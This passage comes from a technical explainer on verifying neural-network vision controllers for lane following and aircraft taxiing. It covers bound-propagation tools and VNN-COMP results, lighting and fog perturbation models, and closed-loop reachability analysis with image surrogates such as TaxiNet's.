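| nnenum | Stopped with a general error |
| ERAN | "Unknown" after 5 seconds |

The researchers blame the max-pooling and tanh layers for the first two failures. They finally got bounds for one image with MathWorks' MATLAB function *estimateNetworkOutputBounds*, which the paper attributes to a toolbox called NNV. The bounds below are pixel positions in the 112-pixel image.

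| ε | Coordinate | Ordinary training | Constrained training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | x | 9 to 107 | 8 to 107 |
| 0.001 | y | 19 to 97 | 15 to 97 |
| 0.01 | x and y | 1 to 112 | 1 to 112 |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.001 is only a quarter of one brightness step, yet the bounds allow the path point to be almost anywhere in the image. Under JetBot's steering rule, with a forward distance of 0.375, x values of 9 and 107 correspond to angles of 66 degrees left and 68 degrees right. At an ε of 0.01, the bounds cover the whole image, and the tanh layer already guarantees that the point lies within it. Constrained training did not tighten the bounds, and at the smaller ε it made them slightly wider.

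### A sensitive network or a loose bound

The researchers interpret the wide bounds as a sign that the network is sensitive to small changes in its input. But a loose calculation could also produce wide bounds, as the interval calculation did for the two-neuron network. MathWorks warns that the function's bounds "may not be tight".

An adversarial search can help tell these explanations apart because the range it finds cannot extend beyond the true range. The builder runs PGD twice, once to push x as high as possible and once to push it as low as possible. Each run ends with an actual image, so the network can produce both outputs.

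Suppose the network puts the path point at x = 56 on the stored image, and the search finds neighbouring images with outputs of 51 and 61. The true range then includes 51 to 61 and lies within the calculated outer range of 9 to 107. A reasonable δ for this robot is about 3 pixels, which changes the steering angle by roughly 8 degrees when the forward distance is 0.375. The network fails because both outputs differ from 56 by 5 pixels, and tightening the outer range would not change that result. If the search had reached only 54 and 58, the question would stay open until a better calculation narrowed the outer range.

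The researchers had a PGD search, but they report no such inner range for the image in the table. Their results suggest that loose bounds are at least part of the explanation, because constrained training made the network much steadier on the images the search found but did not shrink the computed range. This evidence isn't conclusive, because PGD may have missed worse images and the bounds are for a single image.

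Camera noise offers a rough way to check whether the bound is loose without special software. If the bound of 9 to 107 were nearly exact, changing every pixel by 0.001 could move the path point by about 49 pixels in either direction. If the network responds proportionally to such small changes, its sensitivities to the 12,544 pixels would have to average 3.9 pixels of movement per unit of brightness. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 would then make the path point jitter by at least 0.01 × 3.9 × √12,544, or 4.4 pixels. If the point moves by less than a pixel when the robot is parked in steady light, the bound is probably loose.

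A search can miss violations, so finding none does not prove that none exist. One set of tasks in the annual verification competition contains networks with counterexamples deliberately hidden from PGD. SobolBox, a search tool, spreads sample images evenly through the allowed set, picks those with the most extreme outputs and refines them. Its developer describes its "no violation" results as high-confidence but unsound. It accepts at most 21,201 inputs, which is enough for the LEGO network but not for a colour image of 200 by 66 pixels, which has 39,600 inputs.

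### What the tools can do now

Verifiers have improved since the LEGO study. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) ranked 13 tools on 3,373 tasks in the main track. The previous year's report, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025), ranked seven. Each task requires a tool to prove a property or find a counterexample within a time limit.

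| Tool (2026) | Tasks solved | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 |

α,β-CROWN won in both years. It supports max-pooling and tanh, the two layers that caused trouble in the LEGO study. Vibecheck is a newcomer that its developers created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic program that runs a PGD search and then computes linear bounds, with no splitting. It settled 46% of the tasks, so a builder can reasonably try those two steps before anything more elaborate. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample, which is a good reason to confirm an important result with a second tool.

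The competition also includes regression networks. One group of tasks, from 2022, uses three convolutional networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft components from sensor readings. These networks have 60,000 to 262,000 weights, about the size of the LEGO network, but only 400 to 800 inputs, and the robustness tasks alter at most 16 of these inputs. Another group combines the taxiing aircraft's controller with an image generator, which reduces the input to four numbers. The largest network with max-pooling has 138 million weights. Its 18 tasks range from changing one pixel to changing all 150,528 input values, so its inclusion doesn't mean that tools can routinely prove robustness to a change in a whole image.

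To state the property for a regression network, the builder lists the ways the property could fail, and the tool tries to prove that none can happen. A path point can fail in four ways, because x and y can each be more than δ too low or too high. The standard file format for properties allows such lists.

Since MATLAB's first 2026 release, the function from the LEGO study can use α-CROWN and can read networks from PyTorch, a common training program, or from ONNX files, a standard format for exchanging networks. MathWorks also offers plain interval propagation, so a builder can compare the two bounds on the same network. If CROWN gives a much narrower range than intervals, loose bounds were a large part of the original problem. The LEGO images are public, so anyone can retrain the network and repeat the calculation.

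Some changes to the network make verification easier. MathWorks recommends removing a final layer that is not fully connected. For the LEGO network, the builder can compute the output range without tanh and then apply tanh to its two ends, which loses no precision because tanh always increases. Max-pooling is harder to remove. The larger of two values a and b equals b + ReLU(a − b), so choosing the largest of four adds three bends. The LEGO network has 3,920 such groups, which add 11,760 bends to the 16,064 from its ReLUs. Ghalan and colleagues avoided max-pooling by shrinking the image with convolutional layers that move their windows several pixels at a time.

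The training method also matters. Certified training includes the computed bound in the loss, instead of relying only on counterexamples found by a search. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained this way to sort small colour photographs into ten categories. With an ε of 2/255, or about 0.008, one network classified 84% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN certified 66% as both correct and robust. With an ε of 8/255, the figures for a network of the same design fell to 57% and 35%. These are classifiers with 3,072 inputs, so the numbers don't carry over to a path follower, but they suggest a builder may have to give up some accuracy for a provable bound.

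The proof covers the copy of the network that the verifier reads, which may differ from the one on the robot. Verifiers usually work on an exported file, and many assume exact arithmetic, whereas the robot's computer rounds. In *TORCHLEAN*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) warn that a mismatch in image preprocessing, or in how a layer treats the edges of a picture, can also produce a valid proof about the wrong network. Their software defines the network once in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and uses that definition both to run the network and to check its bounds. The proofs do not cover the graphics-processor code. A simpler precaution is to run the exported copy and the robot's copy on the same few hundred images and compare the outputs. This catches large mismatches but proves nothing about other images.

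### Images outside the proof

Even tight bounds around all 385 LEGO images would be little evidence about the robot's next drive, because hardly any new frame would fall inside the certified sets. Pixel noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 changes about a third of the pixels by more than 0.01, so an ε of 0.01 would exclude even the next frame taken by a parked robot. With 12,544 pixels, ε would have to be about 0.04 to include that frame.

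Movement changes the image far more. Where a floor of brightness 0.2 meets a line of brightness 0.8, shifting the picture by one pixel changes the pixels along the edge by 0.6. One group of competition tasks covers camera movement by giving each pixel the range of values it takes as the camera moves. The movements are tiny, for example 0.01 mm or 0.00025 degrees. The 1:16 car travels 7 cm between stored frames, 7,000 times as far as the 0.01 mm movement.

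Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* why researchers still verify small regions around stored images. Ideally, the property would cover every image the network will receive in use, but in most cases nobody has a precise mathematical definition of that set, so researchers use small regions around known images instead. Adding more images adds more regions but leaves the network's behaviour between them unproved. The LEGO researchers likewise conclude that such results give no real guarantees for unseen data.

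A certified result can support a narrow claim, for example that pixel noise of up to 0.01 changes the steering by less than 1.5 degrees at 50 marked positions. The result applies to single frames, so it does not establish whether the car stays in its lane over many steps.

Making ε much larger does not solve the problem. Suppose two pictures each have a floor brightness of 0.2 and a line brightness of 0.8, with the line on the left in one and on the right in the other. With an ε of 0.3, every pixel in either picture can become 0.5, so the same blank grey image is within ε of both. The network gives that image only one output, which cannot be close to both the left-hand and right-hand path points, so no useful network can be robust around both pictures. Yet an ε of 0.3 is still too small to cover halving the light, which changes the line by 0.4. Ghalan and colleagues therefore describe each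 lighting change with a single number instead of letting every pixel vary independently.

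## Proving steering limits over a range of lighting

In the five-pixel example, a pixel-wise set needs an ε of 0.4 to cover a halving of the light. Each pixel in that set varies independently, so any floor pixel can be anywhere from 0 to 0.6 and the line anywhere from 0.4 to 1. The set therefore includes images that dimming the lamps could never produce, such as one with a black floor to the left of the line and a floor three times as bright as before to the right.

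With the line in the middle, this image makes the network steer 16 degrees right, and the opposite arrangement makes it steer 14 degrees left. Actually dimming the light from full to half changes the steering by at most 1 degree. The 30-degree range is a correct bound for the pixel-wise set, but nearly all of it comes from images that dimming cannot produce. Ghalan and colleagues make the same objection for road vehicles, arguing that a ball large enough to contain a night-time image also contains images that no camera can form.

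### One or two numbers for the light

The remedy is to describe the lighting change with one or two numbers and let only those vary. An extra layer in front of the network computes the changed pixels from these numbers. For brightness, the layer takes a number b and outputs x + b for every pixel x. For contrast, it takes a number c and outputs μ + c(x − μ), where μ is a fixed reference brightness. In the five-pixel image, μ can be the mean, 0.32.

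Suppose the line is one pixel right of the middle, where the network steers 6 degrees right. Putting the new pixel values through the weights gives:

change in steering = 10b + 4.8(c − 1)

The 10 is the sum of the weights, and the 4.8 is the weighted sum of the pixels' differences from the mean.

| Images allowed | Largest change in steering | Within 1.5°? |
|---|---|---|
| b from −0.1 to 0.1 | 1° | Yes |
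| c from 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.48° | Yes |
| Both together | 1.48° | Yes |
| Every pixel free to change by 0.148 | 7.4° | No |

The last row is the smallest pixel-wise set that contains every image in the row above it. It allows five times as much steering error.

The calculation is exact because this network has a single layer. In a deeper network, bound propagation starts from the ranges of b and c rather than thousands of pixel ranges. Splitting the input range to tighten the bounds is easy with one number but impractical with 12,544 independent pixels.

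A real camera also clips pixel values that fall outside its range. The extra layer can reproduce this with two ReLUs, because ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1) equals z between 0 and 1, 0 below that range and 1 above it. For example, adding b = 0.3 to a line pixel of 0.8 gives z = 1.1, which the layer clips to 1.1 − 0.1 = 1. Existing verifiers can process the layer because it uses only ordinary network operations.

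### Earlier proofs about brightness, contrast and haze

The clipping formula comes from Semantify-NN, a tool for image classifiers presented in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019). For one network that sorts small photographs into ten categories, the researchers measured the largest change in lightness they could certify, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. Converting the change into pixel ranges certified 0.00043 on average. Adding the extra layer raised this to 0.047, and splitting the range into pieces raised it to 0.244. A search found wrong answers at 0.263 on average, so a better verifier could have certified only slightly larger changes.

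Tolerance of pixel-wise changes is also a poor guide to tolerance of weather. *DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021) modelled haze by mixing every pixel with a fixed fog colour. For one picture of a speed sign, one network withstood a pixel-wise change of 0.002 and a haze level of 0.623. A second network withstood a larger pixel-wise change (0.006) but less haze (0.525).

In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) applied the extra layer to a prototype Airbus network, which has about 8,000 ReLUs and classifies 32 by 32 greyscale images as aircraft, vehicles, people or empty scenes. For brightness, the new layer takes the stored pixels as inputs and adds b to each, so brightness and pixel noise can vary together. Contrast multiplies the pixels, and verifiers generally cannot handle a product of two unknowns,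 so they fixed the pixels and built a separate network for each image.

| Change allowed | Pictures | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, b up to ±0.5 | 1,097 | 958 | 139 | 0 |
| Contrast, c from 0.5 to 1.5 | 1,145 | 839 | 306 | 0 |
| Pixel-wise noise up to 0.05 | 1,097 | 235 | 325 | 537 |

Elboher and colleagues conclude that the network is much more vulnerable to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast. The counterexamples would support this even if every unresolved picture turned out to be safe. But "noise" here means the worst pattern anyone could add to the picture, which a sensor's random grain will almost never match. The brightness formula also doesn't clip pixel values, so it allows values such as 1.3, which no camera can record.

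These networks are all classifiers, but the same layer works unchanged in front of a steering network.

### Eight numbers for a whole image

Uniform brightness and contrast parameters do not capture shadows, bends or other differences between road images. SEVIN, which Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) describe in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, learns its parameters from the images instead. It uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses an 80 by 64 grey image into eight numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the image from them.

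The verification has four steps:

1. Encode the recorded images that belong to a given range of steering, for example left turns.
2. Draw a many-sided region around the resulting points in the eight-dimensional space.
3. Join the decoder to the steering network, so that eight numbers go in and a steering value comes out.
4. Use α,β-CROWN to prove that every point in the region gives steering in the right range.

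To cover lighting, Parameshwaran and Wang retrained the autoencoder with images of varied brightness from the CARLA simulator. They checked five properties. Two require the network never to steer the wrong way, and three require it to steer within a narrower range. A DAVE-2-type network satisfied the same four properties with brightness between 80% and 120% of normal and between 60% and 140%. A ResNet-18 satisfied all five in both ranges, but only three between 50% and 150%. Each successful proof took less than a second. They also checked two of the properties pixel by pixel, and SEVIN was seven to eleven times faster. A verifier can therefore handle networks the size of the JetBot's, which is also a ResNet-18, when the set being checked has few dimensions.

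The proofs cover only images that the decoder can produce. Parameshwaran and Wang assume that the network steers almost the same on a rebuilt image as on the original, and they aim for a difference of about 1%. An image that the decoder cannot reproduce, such as one with an unusual reflection, lies outside the proof. The formal definition of the regions is another weakness, because it builds the left-turn region from images on which the steering network already steers left. If the network wrongly steers right on an image of a left-hand bend, that image helps define a different region, and the left-turn proof can still succeed.

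### Fog, night and low sun on two simulated roads

In September 2026, Ghalan and colleagues published a simpler way to describe a change in visibility. They render each camera position twice in CARLA, once in clear conditions and once in fog, at night or in low sun. They then mix the two pictures:

x(s) = clear + s × (degraded − clear)

Only s varies, from 0 for the clear picture to 1 for the fully degraded one. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) had earlier used the same straight line, from a clean picture of a digit to a foggy one, to represent different amounts of fog. The pictures are cropped and shrunk before they reach the network, but both operations are linear, so mixing the small pictures gives the same result as shrinking the mixed large ones.

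The strength s needs a proof over its whole range because the worst steering can lie between the two ends. Suppose one part of a network starts pushing the steering right when s passes 0.2, and another starts pulling it back, twice as fast, when s passes 0.6:

change in steering = 5 × ReLU(s − 0.2) − 10 × ReLU(s − 0.6)

The steering change is zero in the clear picture and in full fog but 2 degrees at s = 0.6, so tests at the two ends would miss it. Plain interval propagation over the whole range gives a limit of 4 degrees. Cutting the range into four pieces lowers the limit to 2.75 degrees, and cutting it into 16 lowers it to 2.19. Ghalan and colleagues used CROWN with 16 pieces at every camera position. With only four pieces, the bound for one case was 1.07 times the tolerance. The more elaborate α-CROWN took far longer and gave almost no improvement.

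The networks had to be small enough to verify, so the researchers used distillation, which means training a small network to copy a larger one. The larger network was a PilotNet-type design with about 107,000 ReLUs that learned first from a conventional controller and then through rounds of DAgger. The small networks each have three convolutional and two fully connected layers. The two for the highway have 5,152 and 15,456 ReLUs. The two for an arterial road, which has tighter bends and needed larger images, have 50,944 and 101,888, so the largest copy is nearly the size of the original. In each pair, the researchers trained the smaller network only on clear images and the larger one on all four conditions.

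For each condition, the researchers bounded how much the steering could differ between the mixed picture and the clear one at a series of positions along the road. They averaged these differences over the lap and certified the network if the average could never exceed the steering tolerance of 0.0120. The strength of the condition may differ from one position to the next, so the laps covered include one that passes in and out of fog.

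### Where the proofs matched the driving

Each network also drove three laps in each condition. The clear condition is left out below because comparing it with itself always gives a difference of zero and its certificate is meaningless. The car could drift 0.67 m before leaving its lane.

| Road and training | Condition | Largest offset in driving | Verdict from the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | Fog | 0.40 m | Certified |
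| | Night | Left the lane | Refused |
| | Low sun | Left the lane | Refused |
| Highway, all conditions | Fog | 0.11 m | Certified |
| | Night | 0.26 m | Certified |
| | Low sun | 0.16 m | Certified |
| Arterial, clear only | Fog | Left the lane | Refused |
| | Night | Left the lane | Refused |
| | Low sun | Left the lane | Refused |
| Arterial, all conditions | Fog | 0.59 m | Refused |
| | Night | 0.30 m | Refused |
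| | Low sun | 0.67 m | Certified |

The verdicts match how the networks drove in all six highway cases and in four of the six arterial road cases. No certified network left its lane, although the arterial network in low sun used the whole allowance.

For the clear-trained network on the arterial road, full-strength fog moved the average steering by 0.69 times the tolerance and full-strength low sun moved it by 0.37 times, so both would have passed a check at full strength alone. But fog moved it by 1.01 times the tolerance at 41% strength, and low sun by 1.87 times at 60% strength.

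For the two clean-driving cases that the method rejected, fog and night with the fully trained network, Ghalan and colleagues found actual sequences of varying strength along the road that moved the average by 1.179 and 1.210 times the tolerance. Loose bounds therefore did not cause the rejections. No single strength took either case past the tolerance, so the simulator, which applies one strength to a whole lap, could not have shown this. On a classroom floor, strength normally varies, because one end of the track may be under a lamp and the other in shade. The worst sequence is still pessimistic, because it may jump from bright to dark between neighbouring positions whenever that increases the error.

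### Problems with the averages and the blends

The clear-trained network left the arterial road in full-strength fog and low sun, where the calculated average was well inside the tolerance, so the intermediate peaks do not explain those failures. The criterion was therefore wrong twice for the lighting the car actually faced. The low-sun failure on the highway appears to follow the same pattern, since its average exceeded the limit only when the strength varied along the road. The verdicts were correct because the set also contained harsher lighting. Ghalan and colleagues have not yet driven the car at the intermediate strengths, so the failures predicted there are untested.

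Averaging over a lap is the most likely reason for the misses. The arterial lap has 133 positions, spaced 1.6 seconds and about 14 m apart, so the average covers more than three minutes of driving. The tolerance is the error that takes the car out of its lane in 1.85 seconds. An error of ten times the tolerance at one position raises the average by only 0.075 times the tolerance, but by the formula it would carry the car 6.7 m sideways in 1.85 seconds. Averaging over 1.85 seconds instead would need more closely spaced positions, because the car now passes only one or two in that time.

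The method also measures the weather's effect relative to the same network's steering in clear conditions. The fully trained arterial network already drifted 0.40 m on clear laps, so it had less than half of the allowance left, whereas the tolerance assumes the car has all of it.

Some of the results depend heavily on T, which the researchers fitted on the highway as 1.85 seconds. The highway verdicts hold over a range of T whose upper end is 1.7 times its lower end. The arterial results are closer to the limit. Lowering T to 1.83 seconds brings the intermediate fog peak back within tolerance, and lowering it to 1.65 seconds does the same for the two sequences that led to the refusals. The low-sun peak of 1.87 stays outside tolerance until T drops to about 1.35 seconds.

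Mixing a clear picture with a densely foggy one makes distant road easier to see than it would be in real, lighter fog. If dense fog lets through half the light from 10 m away, it lets through 3% from 50 m. An equal mix of the clear and foggy pictures raises these figures to 75% and 52%, but real fog that lets through 75% at 10 m would let through only 24% at 50 m. Mixing also misrepresents low sun, because shadows fade in at their final position instead of moving as the sun sinks.

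Ghalan and colleagues first tried a standard formula for fog. Although it reproduced the simulator's foggy pictures reasonably well (an R² of 0.848 on the road area), they abandoned it because the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the rendered fog. The mixed pictures at intermediate strength need the same check, which would mean rendering some thinner fog and comparing the network's steering on the two sets of pictures.

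The claim about coverage is also less impressive than it sounds, because the steering at each position depends only on the strength there. Ten strengths at each of 133 positions make 10^133 combinations, which Ghalan and colleagues call impossible to drive or to sample, but the worst combination is just the worst strength at each position. Running the network on 1,330 mixed pictures finds it. Ordinary sampling could also have found the peaks at 41% and 60%. The bound is needed to rule out a worse strength between the samples, though for a ReLU network an exact method can do this too. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) describes an algorithm that cuts the line between two pictures into pieces on which the output changes at a constant rate, so the worst steering must be at the end of a piece.

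All the work was done in one simulator at constant speed, with no real sensor. Luck may also have played a part in the networks' certification. The researchers trained 16 more networks on all four arterial conditions and tested their driving against a stricter limit, and none passed.

### Real pairs from a room with switchable lamps

Ghalan and colleagues rejected a collection of real road photographs in matched clear and bad conditions and used a simulator instead, because a real car cannot return to exactly the same camera position in different weather. A small robot indoors can stay still while someone switches a lamp, so its camera position stays the same. Nobody appears to have tried this with a path follower, so the following is an inference from work on photographs.

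Light from separate lamps adds up. Magar, Hertz and colleagues (2025), in *LightLab*, used this to make training data for a photo-editing program. They photographed 600 scenes from a tripod, each with a lamp off and then on. Subtracting the first picture from the second leaves the lamp's own light, and adding back a fraction γ of it gives the scene with the lamp dimmed:

picture = lamp off + γ × (lamp on − lamp off)

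This uses the same straight line as the fog experiment, but here the images between its endpoints are physically correct. To cover the 1:16 car's declared range, one set of lamps could light the floor to 300 lux and a second set could raise it to 600. Two photographs at each position would then cover every setting of the second set. A third set of lamps would add a second parameter.

The formula holds only if pixel values are proportional to the light. Ordinary camera pictures don't meet this condition, because they have a tone curve that brightens dark areas. If a pixel is 0.2 with the lamp off and 0.8 with it on, averaging the two processed pictures gives 0.5, but with a typical curve the half-dimmed lamp would give about 0.6. The builder can train the network on unprocessed (raw) pictures, or include the curve in the extra layer and accept looser bounds. Exposure time, gain and white balance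 also have to stay fixed. Magar and colleagues used automatic exposure on their phones and corrected for it afterwards, but a robot's builder can lock the settings and make sure that no pixel clips at 600 lux.

On the 11 m track, taking a pair of photographs every 20 cm gives 55 pairs, or 110 photographs. With 16 pieces per pair, the verifier computes 880 bounds. At 1.4 m/s, the robot passes seven photographed positions each second, so the builder can average the steering change over every 1.4 m stretch and compare it with the 1.5-degree tolerance. This would remove the main fault of averaging over the whole lap. With more pairs taken near the lane edges, the builder could also check whether dim light weakens the network's corrections.

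The builder can test the mixing by setting the second lamps to half power, taking a third photograph at a few positions and comparing it with the calculated image. Differences larger than the camera's noise would suggest that a lamp changes colour as it dims, the camera moved, or pixel values are not proportional to the light. A good match applies only to those lamps in those places. Motion blur and exposure lag can be found only in driving tests.

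## Verifying the whole loop with a model of the camera

The proofs so far bound the steering at fixed camera positions. When the vehicle is driving, each steering output affects the next image, so proving that the vehicle stays in its lane requires following the loop for many steps from every possible starting position. A short equation describes the vehicle's movement, but there is no equation for the image, which depends on paint, shadows and the lens as well as the vehicle's position.

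A perception surrogate is a model that fills this gap by producing the camera image for a given vehicle state, such as a position and heading.

### Small errors that add up

*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* shows why bounds on single images are not enough. The researchers searched for small changes to a taxiing aircraft's camera images, taken once a second, that would steer it more than 10 m from the centreline. When no pixel could change by more than 0.02 on a scale of 0 to 1, the aircraft never strayed beyond 5 m. With a limit of 0.028, about seven of the 255 brightness steps, the search found a sequence of 26 images that took it past 10 m.

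With a limit of 0.035, the search found a less obvious failure, in which the aircraft turned right and then sharply left. When the researchers applied the same sequence of changes from other starting points, the aircraft reached the edge only if it crossed the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes. Random changes of the same size never took it beyond 5 m. A robustness proof gives the largest steering change for one image, but it doesn't show where the aircraft will be 26 images later.

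### TaxiNet's equations

Boeing's TaxiNet is the most studied network of this kind. A camera on the right wing of a simulated Cessna photographs the runway, and the network estimates the cross-track error p and the heading error θ. Boeing's version takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels, but most closed-loop proofs use a much smaller network that takes 8 by 16 grey pixels. Software shifts these pixel values so that their mean is always 0.5, which cancels a uniform change in brightness but not a change in contrast.

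Two equations describe the aircraft's movement over a short time Δt:

p ← p + vΔt sin θ
θ ← θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ

The speed v is 5 m/s, the wheelbase L is 5 m and Δt is 0.05 seconds. The steering law introduced earlier, φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ, sets the steering angle once a second. Because v/L is 1 per second, the heading changes by about φ degrees each second.

Suppose the aircraft starts 5 m to the left, parallel to the centreline, and the network's estimates are perfect. The steering angle is −0.74 × 5 = −3.70 degrees, so a second later the aircraft points 3.7 degrees towards the centreline. With steps of 0.05 seconds, its average heading during that second is 1.76 degrees, so it moves 5 × sin 1.76° = 0.15 m inwards. The new steering angle is −0.74 × 4.85 + 0.44 × 3.7 = −1.96 degrees.

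| Time | Position p | Heading θ | Next steering angle φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 5.00 m | 0.0° | −3.70° |
| 1 s | 4.85 m | −3.7° | −1.96° |
| 2 s | 4.44 m | −5.7° | −0.80° |
| 3 s | 3.92 m | −6.5° | −0.06° |
| 4 s | 3.35 m | −6.5° | +0.39° |
| 8 s | 1.46 m | −4.0° | +0.70° |

The aircraft starts to straighten while it is still more than 3 m out. A constant error in the estimates only shifts the line the aircraft settles on. But a real network's error changes with every image, so a proof must account for the range of possible errors in every state the aircraft might reach.

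### Searching for failures in a simulator

Boeing required TaxiNet to keep the aircraft within 1.5 m of the centreline. Fremont and colleagues tested it in a flight simulator, varying the starting position, heading, time of day, clouds and rain. They started some runs up to 8 m from the centreline, so they relaxed the rule for those runs and required the aircraft to come within 1.5 m in 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. Of about 4,000 random runs, 55.2% met the relaxed rule, and in 9.1% the aircraft left the runway.

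Plotting the results against each condition suggested several causes. The network did badly in the early morning, at an intersection where the runway's markings disappeared, and on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's own shadow crossed the picture. To check the shadow's effect, the researchers switched off shadows in the simulator, and the afternoon fluctuations stopped.

They then trained a new network on the same number of images, drawn from the full range of conditions, and it met the rule in 82% of runs. Another network, trained on a fresh set with a larger share of images from near the intersection and the start of the runway, met the rule in 86% of runs and left the runway in 0.5%, but it drove worse elsewhere. Adding intersection images to the earlier training set instead lowered the share of runs that met the rule to 73%.

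Each failure found this way is a specific run that an engineer can repeat and investigate. The search does not prove that the remaining conditions are safe, however many runs succeed.

### A generator in place of the camera

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* replaced the camera with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator tries to distinguish them from real ones. In this paper, 10,000 flight-simulator pictures from a 200 m stretch of runway served as the real images.

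The generator takes p, θ and two extra inputs for whatever else varies, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible. The researchers joined it to the steering network to form a single network that turns these four numbers into a steering angle. Bound propagation can handle four inputs far more easily than thousands of free pixels.

They used it to compute reachable sets. A reachable set contains every state the aircraft could be in at a given time. The calculation works as follows:

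1. Divide positions from −11 to 11 m and headings from −30 to 30 degrees into a grid of 128 by 128 cells. Each cell is 17 cm by 0.47 degrees.
2. For each cell, compute the lowest and highest steering angles the joined network can output, for any values of the two extra inputs.
3. Put these extremes into the equations of motion, and mark every cell the aircraft could enter next.
4. Start with all cells within 10 m and 10 degrees of the centreline, and repeat until the marked set stops changing.

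After 16 seconds, the set had shrunk to a small region near the centreline and stopped changing. This proves that the simulated aircraft reaches that region from all of those starts and stays there, for every image the generator can produce. A separate calculation could not prove safety for starts near the runway's edge with the aircraft pointing outwards, where it probably has no room to turn.

The generator often made faulty images when the extra inputs were near −1 or 1, so the researchers limited them to between −0.8 and 0.8. The proof therefore does not cover any real view that the generator could produce only with the removed values.

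### Measured errors in place of images

A surrogate can also leave out the images and model only the network's mistakes. For *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) ran Boeing's TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images. They divided the taxiway into five bands and the headings into left, straight and right, then counted how often the network confused one band or heading with another. The table gives the results for heading.

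| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

These percentages, with similar ones for position, become the probabilities in a model of the whole loop. Suppose the aircraft is in the centre and pointing straight ahead. Multiplying the probabilities for each pair of estimates gives a 61% chance of going straight, a 27% chance of turning right and a 12% chance of turning left. After a right turn, the aircraft has a 3.7% chance of wrongly turning right again, which would take it past the 35-degree heading limit. The chance of exceeding this limit within two decisions is therefore about 0.27 × 0.037, or 1%.

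A program called a model checker adds up such probabilities over every possible sequence. It took less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps. The measured percentages are uncertain, so the researchers also computed confidence intervals for the results, but they could not get beyond four steps in two hours with this method.

This method gives a probability of failure, whereas the reachable set gives a yes or no. The probability is reliable only if errors in successive images are independent. The network fails to recognise a right-hand heading in 48.4% of images. If the errors are independent, the probability of three failures in a row is 11%. If a shadow lasting several seconds causes them, that probability could be close to 48%.

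The model also assumes that the images in use come from the same distribution as the test images. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, propose a way to check this. They give each probability a range instead of a single value and prove a limit on the probability of failure that holds for every model within those ranges. In a new environment, they collect fresh runs and compute how likely it is that the new error rates fall within the old ranges. The result is a statement such as "we have 90% confidence that the aircraft is safe in at least 95% of runs". They tested the method on an artificial example and a simulated car on a hill, not on TaxiNet.

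Verification can also work backwards from the safety requirement. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) leave out the camera and network and calculate which sequences of estimates would keep the aircraft safe. They could not prove that TaxiNet produces only such sequences, so they suggest checking its outputs against the safe sequences during operation.

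### Proving several steps together

The reachable sets from the GAN were larger than they needed to be. For example, in the cell with positions p from 5 to 5.17 m and headings θ from 0 to 0.47 degrees, perfect estimates would give a steering angle φ between −4.03 and −3.70 degrees. The heading one second later is about θ + φ, and adding the two ranges gives −4.03 to −3.23 degrees, a width of 0.80. But the lower end of that range pairs a heading of 0 with a steering angle of −4.03 degrees, which the aircraft uses only when its heading is 0.47 degrees. Substituting the steering law for φ gives a new heading of 0.56θ − 0.74p, which has a width of only 0.39 degrees.

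Rounding to whole cells widens the set again. A range of 0.39 degrees that crosses a cell boundary becomes two full cells, or 0.94 degrees, and the next step starts from this larger range.

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) reduces both errors. It analyses the equations of motion together with the network, which preserves the link between heading and steering. It also combines two steps of the loop into one calculation, so rounding happens less often.

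| Method | Cells reached from one cell in two steps | Cells in the final set | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55 | 661 | Not reported |
| Motion included, one step at a time | 40 | 383 | 51 hours |
| Motion included, two steps together | 25 | 240 | 3,955 hours |

A proof sometimes succeeds only with the extra precision. With cells twice as large in each direction, only the two-step method could show that the aircraft stays on the runway. But it took 77 times as much computing as the one-step method.

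Cai and colleagues also tried a simulated car that must brake before it hits a stopped vehicle. They divided the possible combinations of distance and speed into 10,000 cells, and the controller acts 20 times a second. When they analysed one step at a time, they could not prove any cell safe, even with the car far away and almost stationary. At 0.3 m/s the car moves 1.5 cm per step, but rounding to whole cells can turn that into 60 cm. After 100 steps, the calculated set of possible states includes a collision.

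With three steps together, they proved 2,669 cells safe. Simulation found collisions from 3,463 others, which left 3,868 cells, or 38.7%, undecided.

### Lighting as an input to the surrogate

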